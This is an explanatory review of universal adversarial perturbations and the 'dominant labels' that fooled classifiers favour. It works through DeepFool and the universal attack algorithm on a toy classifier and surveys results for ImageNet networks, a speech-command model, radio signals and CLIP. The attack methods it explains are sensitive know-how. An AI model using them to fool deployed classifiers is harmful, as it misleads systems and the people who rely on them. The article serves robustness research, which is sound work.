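# Do fooled neural networks favour an average or dominant label?

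## How classifiers are fooled and what an average label could mean

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with many numbers that training adjusts using labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong label. Attackers usually compute a separate perturbation for each picture. In 2016 researchers showed that one fixed change, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on most pictures. They also noticed that the network tends to give the fooled pictures one of a few wrong labels, called dominant labels, even though the attack did not target any particular label.

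A dominant label may be a kind of average or default that a network outputs when an input carries little usable information. This idea is hard to test without defining "average". The word has at least four meanings here, and they can point to different labels. All four depend on how a network assigns labels.

### Logits, boundaries and the size of a change

A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and assigns the label with the highest logit. The inputs that receive a given label form its decision region. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit.

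A toy classifier makes this concrete. Let the input be just two numbers, p and q, and let there be three classes with these logits:

- cat = 17 − 4p − q
- dog = 4 − p + 3q
- ship = −3 + 6p − q

The input (1, 1) gets logits of 12 for cat, 6 for dog and 2 for ship, so its label is cat. A real photograph has many thousands of numbers instead of two, and a real network's logits are curved functions of them, but the label is still the class with the highest logit.

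An attacker wants to change the label with a small perturbation, and two common measures of its size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number. A perturbation of (3, 4) therefore has an L2 norm of 5 and an L-infinity norm of 4. A limit on the L2 norm lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot, whereas a limit on the L-infinity norm allows only small changes, but to every pixel.

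Attacks also differ in whether the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines a targeted attack as a search for a nearby input that gets a chosen wrong label, and an untargeted attack as a search for one that gets any label other than the original. The distinction also applies to universal perturbations. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted one as a single bounded change that sends a large set of inputs to a class the attacker chooses. Those inputs end up under one label by design, but it is less clear why untargeted attacks have a similar result when the attacker hasn't chosen a label.

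### DeepFool: crossing the nearest boundary

The best-known universal attack is built from the steps of an older attack on single inputs, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed to find very small perturbations. DeepFool estimates how far away each rival class is and then crosses the nearest boundary. If c is the current label and k a rival, the estimated distance is

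$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_2}$$

Here f is a logit, and its gradient (the ∇ term) lists how fast that logit rises as each input number increases. The top of the fraction is the gap between the rival's logit and the leading one, and the bottom is how fast that gap closes when the input moves in the direction that closes it fastest.

For the toy input (1, 1), dog's logit is 6 below cat's. Their gradients differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the dog boundary is 6/5 = 1.2 away. Ship's logit is 10 below cat's, but their gradients differ by (10, 0), which has length 10, so the ship boundary is 1.0 away. DeepFool therefore moves the input toward ship, the class with the *lowest* logit. Raising p by 1 brings the input to (2, 1), where cat and ship tie at 8, and a slight overshoot changes the label to ship.

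The label an attack reaches depends on how the attacker measures the size of the change to the input. For the L-infinity norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of by the length of the gradient difference vector. Dog is then 6/7, or about 0.86, away and ship is still 1.0 away, so the attack ends at dog. Both attacks use the same network and input, and neither has a target.

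One step is enough in the toy classifier because its boundaries are flat, but a real network's boundaries are curved. DeepFool treats them as flat around the current point, takes a step, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though in practice it finds very small ones. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, the average perturbation had about 0.2% of the length of the image.

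The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of standard attacks, notes that DeepFool works only in the untargeted case, so a user cannot choose which wrong label it produces. The input gets the label of the first new region it enters.

### From single steps to a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper published at a computer-vision conference in 2017, turned these steps into one perturbation for all images. Their algorithm works through a set of sample images and gradually builds up a single vector v:

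1. Start with v at zero.
2. Take the next image and add v to it. If its label has already changed, leave v alone and move on.
3. If the label has not changed, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that changes it, and add that step to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the closest vector that respects the limit. Under an L2 limit this means shrinking v, and under an L-infinity limit it means clipping each pixel's change.
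5. After a full pass over the images, compute the fooling ratio, the share of images whose label v changes. Stop if it has reached the wanted level, and otherwise make another pass.

Two rounds on the toy classifier show how this works. The first image, (1, 1), contributes the step towards ship, so v becomes (1.02, 0). The second image, (0, 2), also starts as a cat. Adding v moves it to (1.02, 2), which is still a cat, but dog is now about 0.39 away and ship about 0.98. DeepFool crosses into dog, and v grows to roughly (1.26, 0.32), with a length of about 1.30. This same v turns the first image into a ship and the second into a dog. If the length limit had been 1.2, the projection in step 4 would have shrunk v, and the second image would have gone back to being a cat.

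For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation from 10,000 training images. They limited its L2 norm to 2,000 or its L-infinity norm to 10, each about 4% of the norm of an average image. They measured the fooling ratio on 50,000 images not used to build the perturbation. With the L-infinity limit, the ratio ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. The perturbation's size alone cannot explain this, because on CaffeNet, one of the six, a random vector with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled only 10% of the images, while the universal perturbation fooled 85%.

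The algorithm uses no target label. Each step goes to the nearest boundary, whichever class lies behind it. The algorithm skips any image that already has a wrong label, whichever label that is, and its stopping rule depends only on how many labels have changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that the algorithm finds the dominant labels without anyone imposing them beforehand. It still favours classes whose boundaries lie close under the chosen norm. Shuffling the sample images gives a different perturbation each time, and the five that the researchers compared for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another.

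Later attacks replaced many parts of the original method. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) lists versions that swap the DeepFool step for projected gradient descent, a more general optimisation method, as well as versions that need no labels and versions that need no images. Evaluation has changed less. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) still compares attacks by their fooling ratio on ImageNet, which is the share of images whose label changes. This ratio doesn't measure which labels the images change to, so an attack's dominant labels can be unknown even when its success rate is well documented.

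### When a class counts as dominant

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the term "dominant label" informally. They drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j wherever most images of class i were reclassified as j, and saw that most arrows led to a few labels. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) defined the term formally in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied a network that sorts short sound clips into twelve classes, mostly spoken commands such as "left" and "stop".

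They begin with pairs of classes. Under a perturbation v, class a is an *attractor* for class i if at least a share α of the inputs in class i receive the label a once v is added. A class b is *dominant* if it draws in at least a share β of all the inputs that did not have the label b to begin with:

$$P_{x:\,f(x)\neq b}\,[\,f(x+v)=b\,] \;\geq\; \beta$$

In this formula, f(x) is the label the network gives to x. With k classes, both shares must exceed 1/(k − 1). In the later journal version, Vadillo and colleagues explain that this is the share each wrong class would get if the inputs were spread evenly over the wrong classes. This is about 9% for twelve classes and about 0.1% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A class could exceed such a low minimum without being remarkable, and Vadillo and colleagues set both thresholds at one third, which is strict but still allows two or even three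 dominant classes under the same perturbation.

They also offer a definition that counts classes instead of inputs, under which b is dominant if it is an attractor for at least a third of the other classes. The two definitions can give different results. For example, with twelve classes of equal size, b might capture half the inputs of four other classes and none from the remaining seven. It would then be an attractor for 4 of the 11 other classes, or 36%, and count as dominant by number of classes. But it would have captured only 18% of the other classes' inputs, well short of a third.

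A more common source of confusion is the choice of denominator. Suppose a network labels 8 of 100 clips "left", and adding a perturbation changes the label of 40 clips, 36 of them to "left". Then "left" has received 90% of the fooled inputs and 36% of all inputs. By the formula above, its share is 36 of the 92 clips not already labelled "left", or 39%. Vadillo and colleagues define dominance by the formula, but when they report how often each class turns up, they count only clips that the network first got right and then got wrong.

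*FG-UAP* (2022), which presents another universal attack on image classifiers, instead measures the share of all predicted labels that belongs to the k most frequent classes. This share includes images that belonged to those classes from the start. Including them makes little difference in ImageNet, where each class starts with only about 0.1% of the images, but it can add several percentage points when there are ten or twelve classes.

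### Four meanings of "average"

A small example training set for the toy classifier helps distinguish the possible meanings of "average label". It contains 300 cats with an average position of (0, 0), 300 dogs with an average of (2, 2) and 400 ships with an average of (3, 0). The classifier labels all three average positions correctly.

The "average label" could mean the label the network gives to the **mean image**, which is the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images. In the toy set the mean image is (1.8, 0.6). Its logits are 9.2 for cat, 4.0 for dog and 7.2 for ship, so the label is cat. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) found plain averages of images blurry and uninformative in work on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. A network still labels such a picture, because some logit has to be the highest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the mean image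 to other images as a perturbation, and it fooled the network on far fewer of them than the universal perturbation did at comparable sizes. That experiment doesn't show which label the mean image itself would get.

The **central class** is the one whose mean, the average position of its examples, lies closest to the average of all the class means. In the toy set, the average of the three class means is about (1.67, 0.67). The dog mean is 1.37 away from it, the ship mean 1.49 and the cat mean 1.80, so dog is the central class, even though the network classifies the mean image as a cat.

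Whether a class is central can depend on whether distances are measured between raw pixels or between last-layer features, the numbers from which the network computes its logits. Researchers often prefer the features. It can also depend on how the overall average is calculated. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) averages the class means, so every class has equal weight. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, average all the training examples, which gives the same result only if the classes are equally large.

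Papyan and colleagues also describe a case in which the idea of an average label fails because no class is more central than the others. They trained networks on seven image collections, with equal numbers of examples per class, and continued long after the training errors had almost disappeared. The features of each class clustered more tightly around the class mean, and the class means moved towards a perfectly symmetric arrangement in which all of them are equally far from the overall average. The paper calls this neural collapse. The networks they measured were approaching that state but had not reached it, so small differences in distance remained. Only experiments can show whether those differences affect an attack.

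The **majority class** is the class with the most training examples, which is ship in the toy set. It is the simplest of the four to find because you only have to count the labels.

**The best constant prediction.** Suppose that a network had to give the same output for every input. The output that would then minimise its training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is the best constant prediction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, write it as

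$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

where L is the loss and the y's are the correct answers for the N training examples. The input x does not appear in the formula at all. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the solution is the list of class frequencies, which for the toy set is 30% cat, 30% dog and 40% ship. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks pass through such a stage early in training, when their responses mirror how common each label is and ignore the input. Under squared error, the solution is the average of the target values.

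With cross-entropy, the top entry of the best constant prediction is always the majority class, so the two are easy to confuse. Kang and colleagues also trained networks on a task where they differ. The network predicts the reward for each possible answer, which is 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In the toy set, always answering "ship" would earn 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2 points on average, and always answering "cat" or "dog" would earn −2.5. The best constant prediction therefore ranks abstaining first, although ship is still the majority class.

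CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image collections, are balanced, with equally many training examples of each class. A balanced set has no majority class, and the best constant prediction under cross-entropy gives every class the same probability. If a universal perturbation favours one label on a network trained on such a set, label frequencies cannot be the reason. However, the network will still assign the mean image a label, and one class may still lie closest to the centre.

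## How strongly universal attacks favour a few labels

The earliest evidence for dominant labels is a graph by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, drawn for GoogLeNet using the 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set. An arrow links each class to the label that most of its images receive. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows within a cluster pointed to the same label. Later researchers counted the images assigned to each label. The top label's share ranges from about 10% to 99%, depending on the network, the data, the attack and the denominator.

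### ImageNet photos

Part of the graph's pattern follows from how the researchers drew it. No more than one label can receive most of a class's images, so each class has at most one outgoing arrow. Any such graph splits into clusters that each end in a single label or a closed loop. The shape of the clusters is informative because the arrows could have formed long chains, with terriers turning into wolves and wolves into foxes. Instead, most arrows in each cluster went straight to the same label.

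The graph doesn't show how many images ended up with the dominant labels. A class whose images scattered over many labels has no outgoing arrow, and the published drawing omits labels without arrows. The graph also covers only GoogLeNet. For all six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead report fooling ratios. Under the L-infinity limit, the perturbations fooled 93.7% of the validation images on VGG-F, 93.3% on CaffeNet, 84.0% on ResNet-152, 78.9% on GoogLeNet, 78.3% on VGG-16 and 77.8% on VGG-19. Under the L2 limit, the ratios ranged from 82.0% on GoogLeNet to 90.3% on VGG-16. GoogLeNet's ratio is among the three lowest under both limits, so an unusually successful attack doesn't explain its dominant labels.

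A small replication found a less clear pattern. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Waris Radji (2022) retrained the last layer of a network called VGG-11 to sort photos into 20 classes, then used 1,000 images to build a perturbation that fooled the network on 56% of them. Radji's graph shows how many images moved between each pair of labels, including the smaller groups that the ImageNet graph leaves out. Some labels stood out, but many images moved to a related class, such as from cat to dog. Radji gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how strong the bias was.

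The first clear percentage for ImageNet comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. Their attack, which does not use DeepFool, compares an image's logits before and after adding the perturbation, and adjusts the perturbation to make the two sets of logits differ as much as possible in direction. This objective does not refer to any class, including the correct one. Clipping keeps every pixel's change within 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On VGG16, the perturbation fooled 97.4% of the validation images, and the network labelled 90.1% of *all* the images "brain coral". Only about 0.1% of the images belong to any one class, so almost all the images labelled brain coral had a different label before, and they made up about 92% of the fooled images.

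*FG-UAP* extends the count to nine networks. Its attack resembles the previous one but compares last-layer features instead of logits. Six networks are convolutional, which means they process an image by sliding small grids of weights across it. The other three, from the DeiT family, are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at once. The table gives each network's fooling ratio and the share of all predictions that its most frequent labels received.

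| Network | Fooling ratio | Top label | Top three labels | Top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77% | 35.18% | 53.66% | 60.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53% | 82.15% | 83.71% | 84.49% |
| VGG16 | 98.45% | 93.32% | 95.43% | 95.95% |
| VGG19 | 97.77% | 93.45% | 94.28% | 94.78% |
| ResNet50 | 96.23% | 51.24% | 82.77% | 91.64% |
| ResNet152 | 95.59% | 86.42% | 91.51% | 93.16% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54% | 78.10% | 81.95% | 83.29% |
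| DeiT-S | 83.47% | 63.79% | 72.40% | 74.12% |
| DeiT-B | 85.58% | 79.32% | 80.44% | 81.09% |

In every network, the top label's share is hundreds of times the 0.1% it would have under an even spread. The transformers show this bias too, so it doesn't depend on convolution. But its strength varies between networks. On VGG19, one label accounts for nearly everything, and the next four add little more than one percentage point. On ResNet50, the top label accounts for only half, and a few others make up most of the rest. AlexNet's top label barely passes the one-third threshold that Vadillo and colleagues set for dominance.

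Brain coral is again the top label on VGG16, and also on VGG19 and GoogLeNet. The other six networks each have a different top label, so there are seven top labels across nine networks trained to recognise the same thousand classes. This attack and the one by Zhang and colleagues agree on VGG16, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because the two attacks have such similar objectives.

### What the fooling ratio leaves out

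AlexNet and VGG19 have the same fooling ratio in the table, 97.77%, but the top label accounts for 35% of the images for AlexNet and 93% for VGG19. Reporting only the fooling ratio would hide this difference.

A label can gain no more images than the attack fools, so a weak attack cannot push one label to 90% of all images, even if every fooled image gets that label. This makes it harder to compare networks that differ in how easily they are fooled. The top label's share of all images is 86% for ResNet152 and 79% for DeiT-B, but the attack fooled fewer images on DeiT-B. Dividing each share by the network's fooling ratio gives the top label's approximate share of the fooled images. That is about 90% for ResNet152 and 93% for DeiT-B, so DeiT-B looks more biased by this measure.

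### Ten perturbations for one speech network

The ImageNet percentages describe one perturbation per network, and a different run of the attack might favour a different label. Vadillo and colleagues repeated their attack ten times on the same speech-command network. Each clip is a list of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed procedure converts the clip into frequency features, and a small network with two convolutional layers assigns it one of twelve labels: ten command words, "silence" and "unknown". The network labelled 85.5% of the test clips correctly before the attack.

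The attack follows the DeepFool-based procedure for images, but keeps a new step in the perturbation only if it raises the share of fooled clips. Each run used 1,200 training clips, 100 per class, and made at most five passes over them. The L2 norm of the perturbation could not exceed 0.1. Vadillo and colleagues then added each perturbation to held-out test clips. They counted the new labels of clips that the network classified correctly without the perturbation but incorrectly with it.

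"Left" was the most frequent wrong label in six of the ten runs, accounting for 59% to 94% of the fooled clips. "Unknown" was the most frequent in three runs, with 50%, 78% and 91%. In each of these nine runs, the two labels together accounted for 95% to 98% of the fooled clips. In the remaining run, "up" accounted for 92% and "left" for only 3%. The network therefore strongly favours two labels, "left" and "unknown", but the most frequent label varies between runs and is occasionally neither of them. The researchers allowed every class in these ten runs and excluded certain classes in others.

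These shares are as high as brain coral's share of the fooled images on VGG16, but the attack was much weaker. On average it fooled 38% of the clips that the network had labelled correctly, with runs ranging from 30% to 46%. In a typical run, "left" and "unknown" together gained somewhat more than a third of those clips. This figure is lower than the 90.1% for brain coral mostly because the attack fools fewer inputs, not because the speech network is much less biased.

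### Why inputs already in the dominant class keep their label

A universal perturbation rarely changes the label of inputs that already belong to the class it favours. In nine of the ten speech runs, it changed the label of at most 4% of the clips in the leading class, while it fooled more than half the clips in some other classes. In the tenth run, "unknown" and "left" split the fooled clips almost evenly, and 15% of the "unknown" clips changed label, probably because some moved to "left".

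The toy classifier shows why inputs already in the dominant class are almost never fooled. Its first perturbation, (1.02, 0), raises the logit for ship by 6.12 and lowers the logits for cat and dog by 4.08 and 1.02. These changes switch the label of cat inputs to ship. On an input already labelled ship, they widen ship's lead over the other two classes, so the label cannot change. The curved logits of a real network don't guarantee this, but Vadillo and colleagues likewise attribute the near-zero fooling to the perturbation increasing the network's confidence in the dominant class.

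The protected class also lowers the fooling ratio. If one of twelve equal-sized classes is immune, the attack can fool at most 11/12 of the inputs, or about 92%. In the speech experiment, leaving out the clips from dominant classes raised the average fooling ratio from 37.9% to 41.7%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the loss is at most about 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

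The dominant class's immunity cannot explain most of the ImageNet photos that keep their label under attack. Zhang and colleagues generated five perturbations for VGG16, and each left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 images with their original label. Only about 50 of these can belong to any one class. The images that kept their label were largely the same from one perturbation to the next, and they tended to contain strong edges or repeated patterns.

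### Radio signals and text

There is less evidence from other kinds of data. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that classifies radio signals into 24 types of modulation, the scheme by which a wave carries information. They report that universal attacks pushed the network towards a small set of types, mainly AM-DSB-SC and, to a lesser extent, 128 QAM. The same happened when they built a separate perturbation for each type of signal instead of one for all.

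However, these attacks were targeted. Sandler and colleagues aimed at each of the 24 types in turn and measured how many signals the network assigned to it. A high score for AM-DSB-SC therefore means that it is an easy target, not that untargeted attacks push signals there, although they may well do so. The paper shows two signals under an untargeted universal perturbation, and the network classified one as 32 APSK and the other as 4 ASK. Two signals are too few to reveal a dominant label or rule one out.

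For text, Vadillo and colleagues say that a 2019 paper by Behjati and colleagues found dominant classes. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes that paper's attack as a sequence of words that can be added to any sentence and causes a large drop in accuracy. Neither account gives the share of sentences that any label received. The survey also covers universal triggers, another text attack, but these aim at a specific prediction and so cannot show which label the network would favour without a target.

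Some text classifiers have only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", so every fooled positive review becomes negative. The minimum share in the definition by Vadillo and colleagues, 1/(k − 1), is 100% when k is 2, so no class can exceed it.

### One filter, but a different change for every image

A universal perturbation adds the same numbers to every input, which might seem essential for producing a dominant label. An attack published in 2026 suggests otherwise. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, share a filter between images instead of a perturbation. A filter is a small grid of weights, in this case 5 by 5 for each colour channel. To find the change to a pixel, the attack multiplies that pixel and its neighbours by the weights and adds up the results. If x is the image and k the filter, the altered image is

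$$x' = x + x * k$$

where the star stands for sliding the filter across the image. The weights are the same for every image, but the change also depends on the pixels under them. One of the smaller, 3-by-3 filters in the paper has weights that nearly cancel out. In a patch of plain sky, where neighbouring pixels are alike, it hardly changes anything, whereas along an edge or in rough grass it can change pixels considerably. Two photos therefore receive different perturbations from the same filter.

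Warnecke and Rieck adjusted the weights to make a network abandon its original label, regardless of which label it chose instead. They optimised filters for ResNet-50 on 1,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others. They measured distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher number means a fainter change. At 30 decibels the typical pixel changes by about 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, and at 20 decibels by about 25.

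At the fainter level, "window screen" accounted for 39.1% of the successful attacks, and no other label accounted for more than 1.6%. At the stronger level, "swing" was the most frequent label at 20.1%, followed by "mountain bike" at 10.4% and "dung beetle" at 3.0%. None of the five most frequent labels at one level was among the top five at the other. These are shares of successful attacks only, so the shares of all images are lower. The filters for the two levels were optimised separately, so the labels could have changed because of the different weights as well as the stronger distortion.

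Both leading labels have shares far above the 0.1% that an even spread would give each label, but well below brain coral's share on VGG16. The filter results show that a favoured label can appear even when every image gets its own pixel change. The shared perturbation may still make a difference, because a filter has far fewer adjustable numbers than an ordinary universal perturbation, and this experiment didn't compare the two on the same network at the same strength.

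### CLIP and other large vision models

Most of these networks have a fixed list of labels. With CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions, the user can change the list without changing the model. The user writes each class name into a short sentence, such as "an image of a ship", and CLIP gives the picture the label whose sentence matches it best.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used a pool of CLIP models to build untargeted universal perturbations that push CLIP's internal representation of a picture away from the original. They then tested the perturbations on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a CLIP model that was not in the pool. No pixel could change by more than 12 out of 255. These are the labels that ViT-L/14 gave most often to the perturbed pictures.

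| Image collection | Number of labels | Most frequent labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ship 87.6%, airplane 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ray 99.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | ice warning 76.0%, stop 4.3% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | cheese factory 30.7%, trench 10.7%, discotheque 8.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | jay 18.0%, dust jacket 3.4%, kuvasz 2.9% |
| Food101 | 101 | cheese plate 16.7%, grilled cheese sandwich 14.6%, cheesecake 12.4% |
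| Cars | 196 | Bentley Arnage 9.8%, Honda Odyssey 8.0% |

The bias is stronger with the CIFAR-100 labels than in any of the ImageNet results. With the ImageNet labels, it is weaker than on any of the nine networks in *FG-UAP*, although "jay" still has 180 times the share it would have if all labels were equally common. Huang and colleagues conclude that their perturbations do not consistently steer the model towards one class.

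Some of this variation may come from the label lists. If a perturbation makes every picture look slightly like cheese, the label "cheese" would take a very large share if it were the only cheese label on the list. Food101 has several cheese labels, and the three in the table take 43.7% between them, so the top label's share can understate how similar the wrong predictions are. CIFAR images are also tiny and contain little detail, which may make them easier to overwhelm. The experiment does not separate this from the effect of the labels.

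On CIFAR-10, the protected class also limits a different measure of success, which Huang and colleagues define as the proportion of the original accuracy that an attack destroys. If a perturbation made a network label every picture a ship, the real ships would still be labelled correctly, so accuracy could not fall below 10% and the attack could not reach 100% success. The strongest version of their attack scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10, averaged over nine models, and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, where one protected class matters less.

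Other recent studies of large vision models measure accuracy or use targeted attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven models trained without labels and one trained with labels. On ImageNet, universal attacks cut accuracy by 38% for the most robust model, MoCoV3, and by 50% for the model trained with labels. Like the fooling ratio, a drop in accuracy does not show which wrong labels the images received. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to build universal perturbations, but the attacker picks the target class for each one.

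Models that describe pictures in free text have no list of labels, so a dominant label would have to be a recurring description. Huang and colleagues tested four such models and printed their captions for three landscape and city photos under an untargeted perturbation. Eight of the twelve captions describe a book or album cover, although the photos show a mountain lake, a waterfall and a palace at sunset. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations. For the full test sets, they report how much caption quality fell but do not count how often any description recurred.

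## The view that dominant labels cover more of the input space

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced universal perturbations, also offered the first explanation for dominant labels. They hypothesised that these labels "occupy large regions in the image space" and are therefore good candidates for fooling most images. They stated this in one sentence and did not define "large" or measure any region.

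A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images that start in different parts of the input space. If one label's region fills most of that space, a perturbation in almost any direction will move most images into it, even if the attacker isn't targeting that label. Moving each image into a different small region would usually take a different perturbation for each, but a universal attack uses only one. If this explanation is right, random perturbations should also move most images into the dominant region. Two research groups tested this prediction, and it failed both times.

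### Random inputs from the whole space

Vadillo and colleagues tested their speech-command network on one million random inputs, each a list of 16,000 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network labelled every one "silence". But in their ten unrestricted universal attacks, "silence" accounted for 0% of the fooled clips, to the nearest percentage point.

Because all of the million draws got the same label, the other eleven labels together very probably fill less than three millionths of the input space. One of those eleven, "left", was the most frequent wrong label in six of the ten attacks. A label can therefore be dominant while covering very little of the input space, and it is possible for no fooled clips to receive the label that covers nearly all of it.

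However, these random inputs are unlike recordings of speech. Each is a loud hiss with no word in it, so "silence" is a reasonable label. Each has an L2 norm of about √(16,000/3), or 73, and lies at least about that far from any real clip. The attack could move a clip by no more than 0.1, so the experiment sampled points some 700 times farther from real clips than the attack could reach.

Image classifiers can also give the same label to many noise images. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million noise images to a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It labelled most of them "8", and they suggest this may be because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. They then gave ImageNet networks a million images of structured noise, made by randomly mixing simple wave patterns. GoogLeNet gave them all the same label,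 a version of VGG19 used six labels, and ResNet152 used 436.

Their table gives the number of empty classes but not the names of the full ones, so it can't show whether GoogLeNet's single label for noise is "brain coral", its top label in *FG-UAP*. GoogLeNet gave the noise images one label and ResNet152 gave them 436, but the two networks' top labels had similar shares under the *FG-UAP* attack, 82% and 86%. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because one of ResNet152's labels might have received nearly all the noise, and the noise images were 32 pixels wide, whereas the networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide.

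Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) also question whether sampling the whole input space is useful. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, they estimate how much decision boundary a network has by sampling points and checking whether a small attack changes their labels. They point out that training data usually occupy a small part of the input space, so sampling all of it picks up structure unrelated to the task. They therefore also sample close to training examples and close to the boundaries between classes. Their method measures the total amount of boundary rather than the size of each label's region, so it doesn't show which labels cover more of the space.

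### Noise added to real photographs

Zhang and colleagues started from natural images, which avoids the problem with the speech test. To get a clear prediction from the hypothesis, they assumed that region size is the only cause of dominant labels and that a label's share of the predictions is proportional to its region's size. They acknowledge that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not explicitly made either assumption.

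If both assumptions hold, brain coral's 90.1% share on VGG16 means its region is bigger than those of the other 999 labels combined. Most random perturbations should then produce "brain coral" too. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the 50,000 validation photos, the labels of 42.7% changed, but the network labelled only 50 of the noisy photos, or 0.1%, "brain coral". The collection has about that many real brain corals, so the noise may have caused hardly any other photos to be labelled "brain coral".

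The noise was clearly strong enough to push photos out of their original regions. It just didn't push them into the dominant one. This rules out the hypothesis with both assumptions attached, but a weaker version is still possible if region size and share are not proportional. Noise picks a direction blindly, whereas an attack searches for an unusually effective one. A region could receive 90% of the photos along the best direction and almost none along a typical direction. (The dominant label can also change with the images used to build the perturbation, which is a separate difficulty for any explanation based on fixed region sizes.)

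### Why a region can be close and still receive little noise

A "large" region might fill much of the whole input space or of the small neighbourhood around natural inputs, or it might extend far in a few directions. A region that is large in one of these senses tends to be large in the others in two or three dimensions, but the three can be unrelated in the 150,528 dimensions of a VGG16 input.

A label could fill all the local volume around the validation photos and still never turn up in a random sample of the total volume. The attack on VGG16 may change each of a photo's 150,528 numbers by up to 10 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255, which covers about 8% of the number's range. The box of allowed changes around one photo therefore fills 0.078 to the power of 150,528 of the input space, or about one part in 10^166,000. Counting the boxes around all 50,000 validation photos increases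 this by less than a factor of 10^5.

Local volume can be just as misleading about distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider an image to which they add Gaussian noise, which shifts each number by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If another label's region lies behind a flat boundary, and a share μ of the noisy copies falls inside it, the distance from the original image to that region is

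$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in this formula. But it does affect the length of the noise, which is about σ√n, or 388σ for VGG16. The table applies the formula to a VGG16 input.

| Share of noisy copies in the region | Distance to the region | Noise length divided by that distance |
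|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 303 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 126 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

From the first row to the last, the share of noisy copies that fall in the region drops by a factor of 100 million, while the region's distance from the photo grows less than fivefold. Even a region that contains one noisy copy in a billion is 65 times closer to the photo than the noisy copies are. So we can't conclude from the 0.1% result for brain coral that its region is far from most photos.

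Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula fits several of them well. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the poodle region is 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. The noise had a length of 31.4, about 166 times the distance the attack found.

A region that fills a substantial share of the space around an image is nevertheless always close to at least half of the noisy copies of that image, which supports part of the original hypothesis. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that if a region of any shape contains a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of it. However, a region can also be close to an image without filling much of the space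 around it, as a thin spike can.

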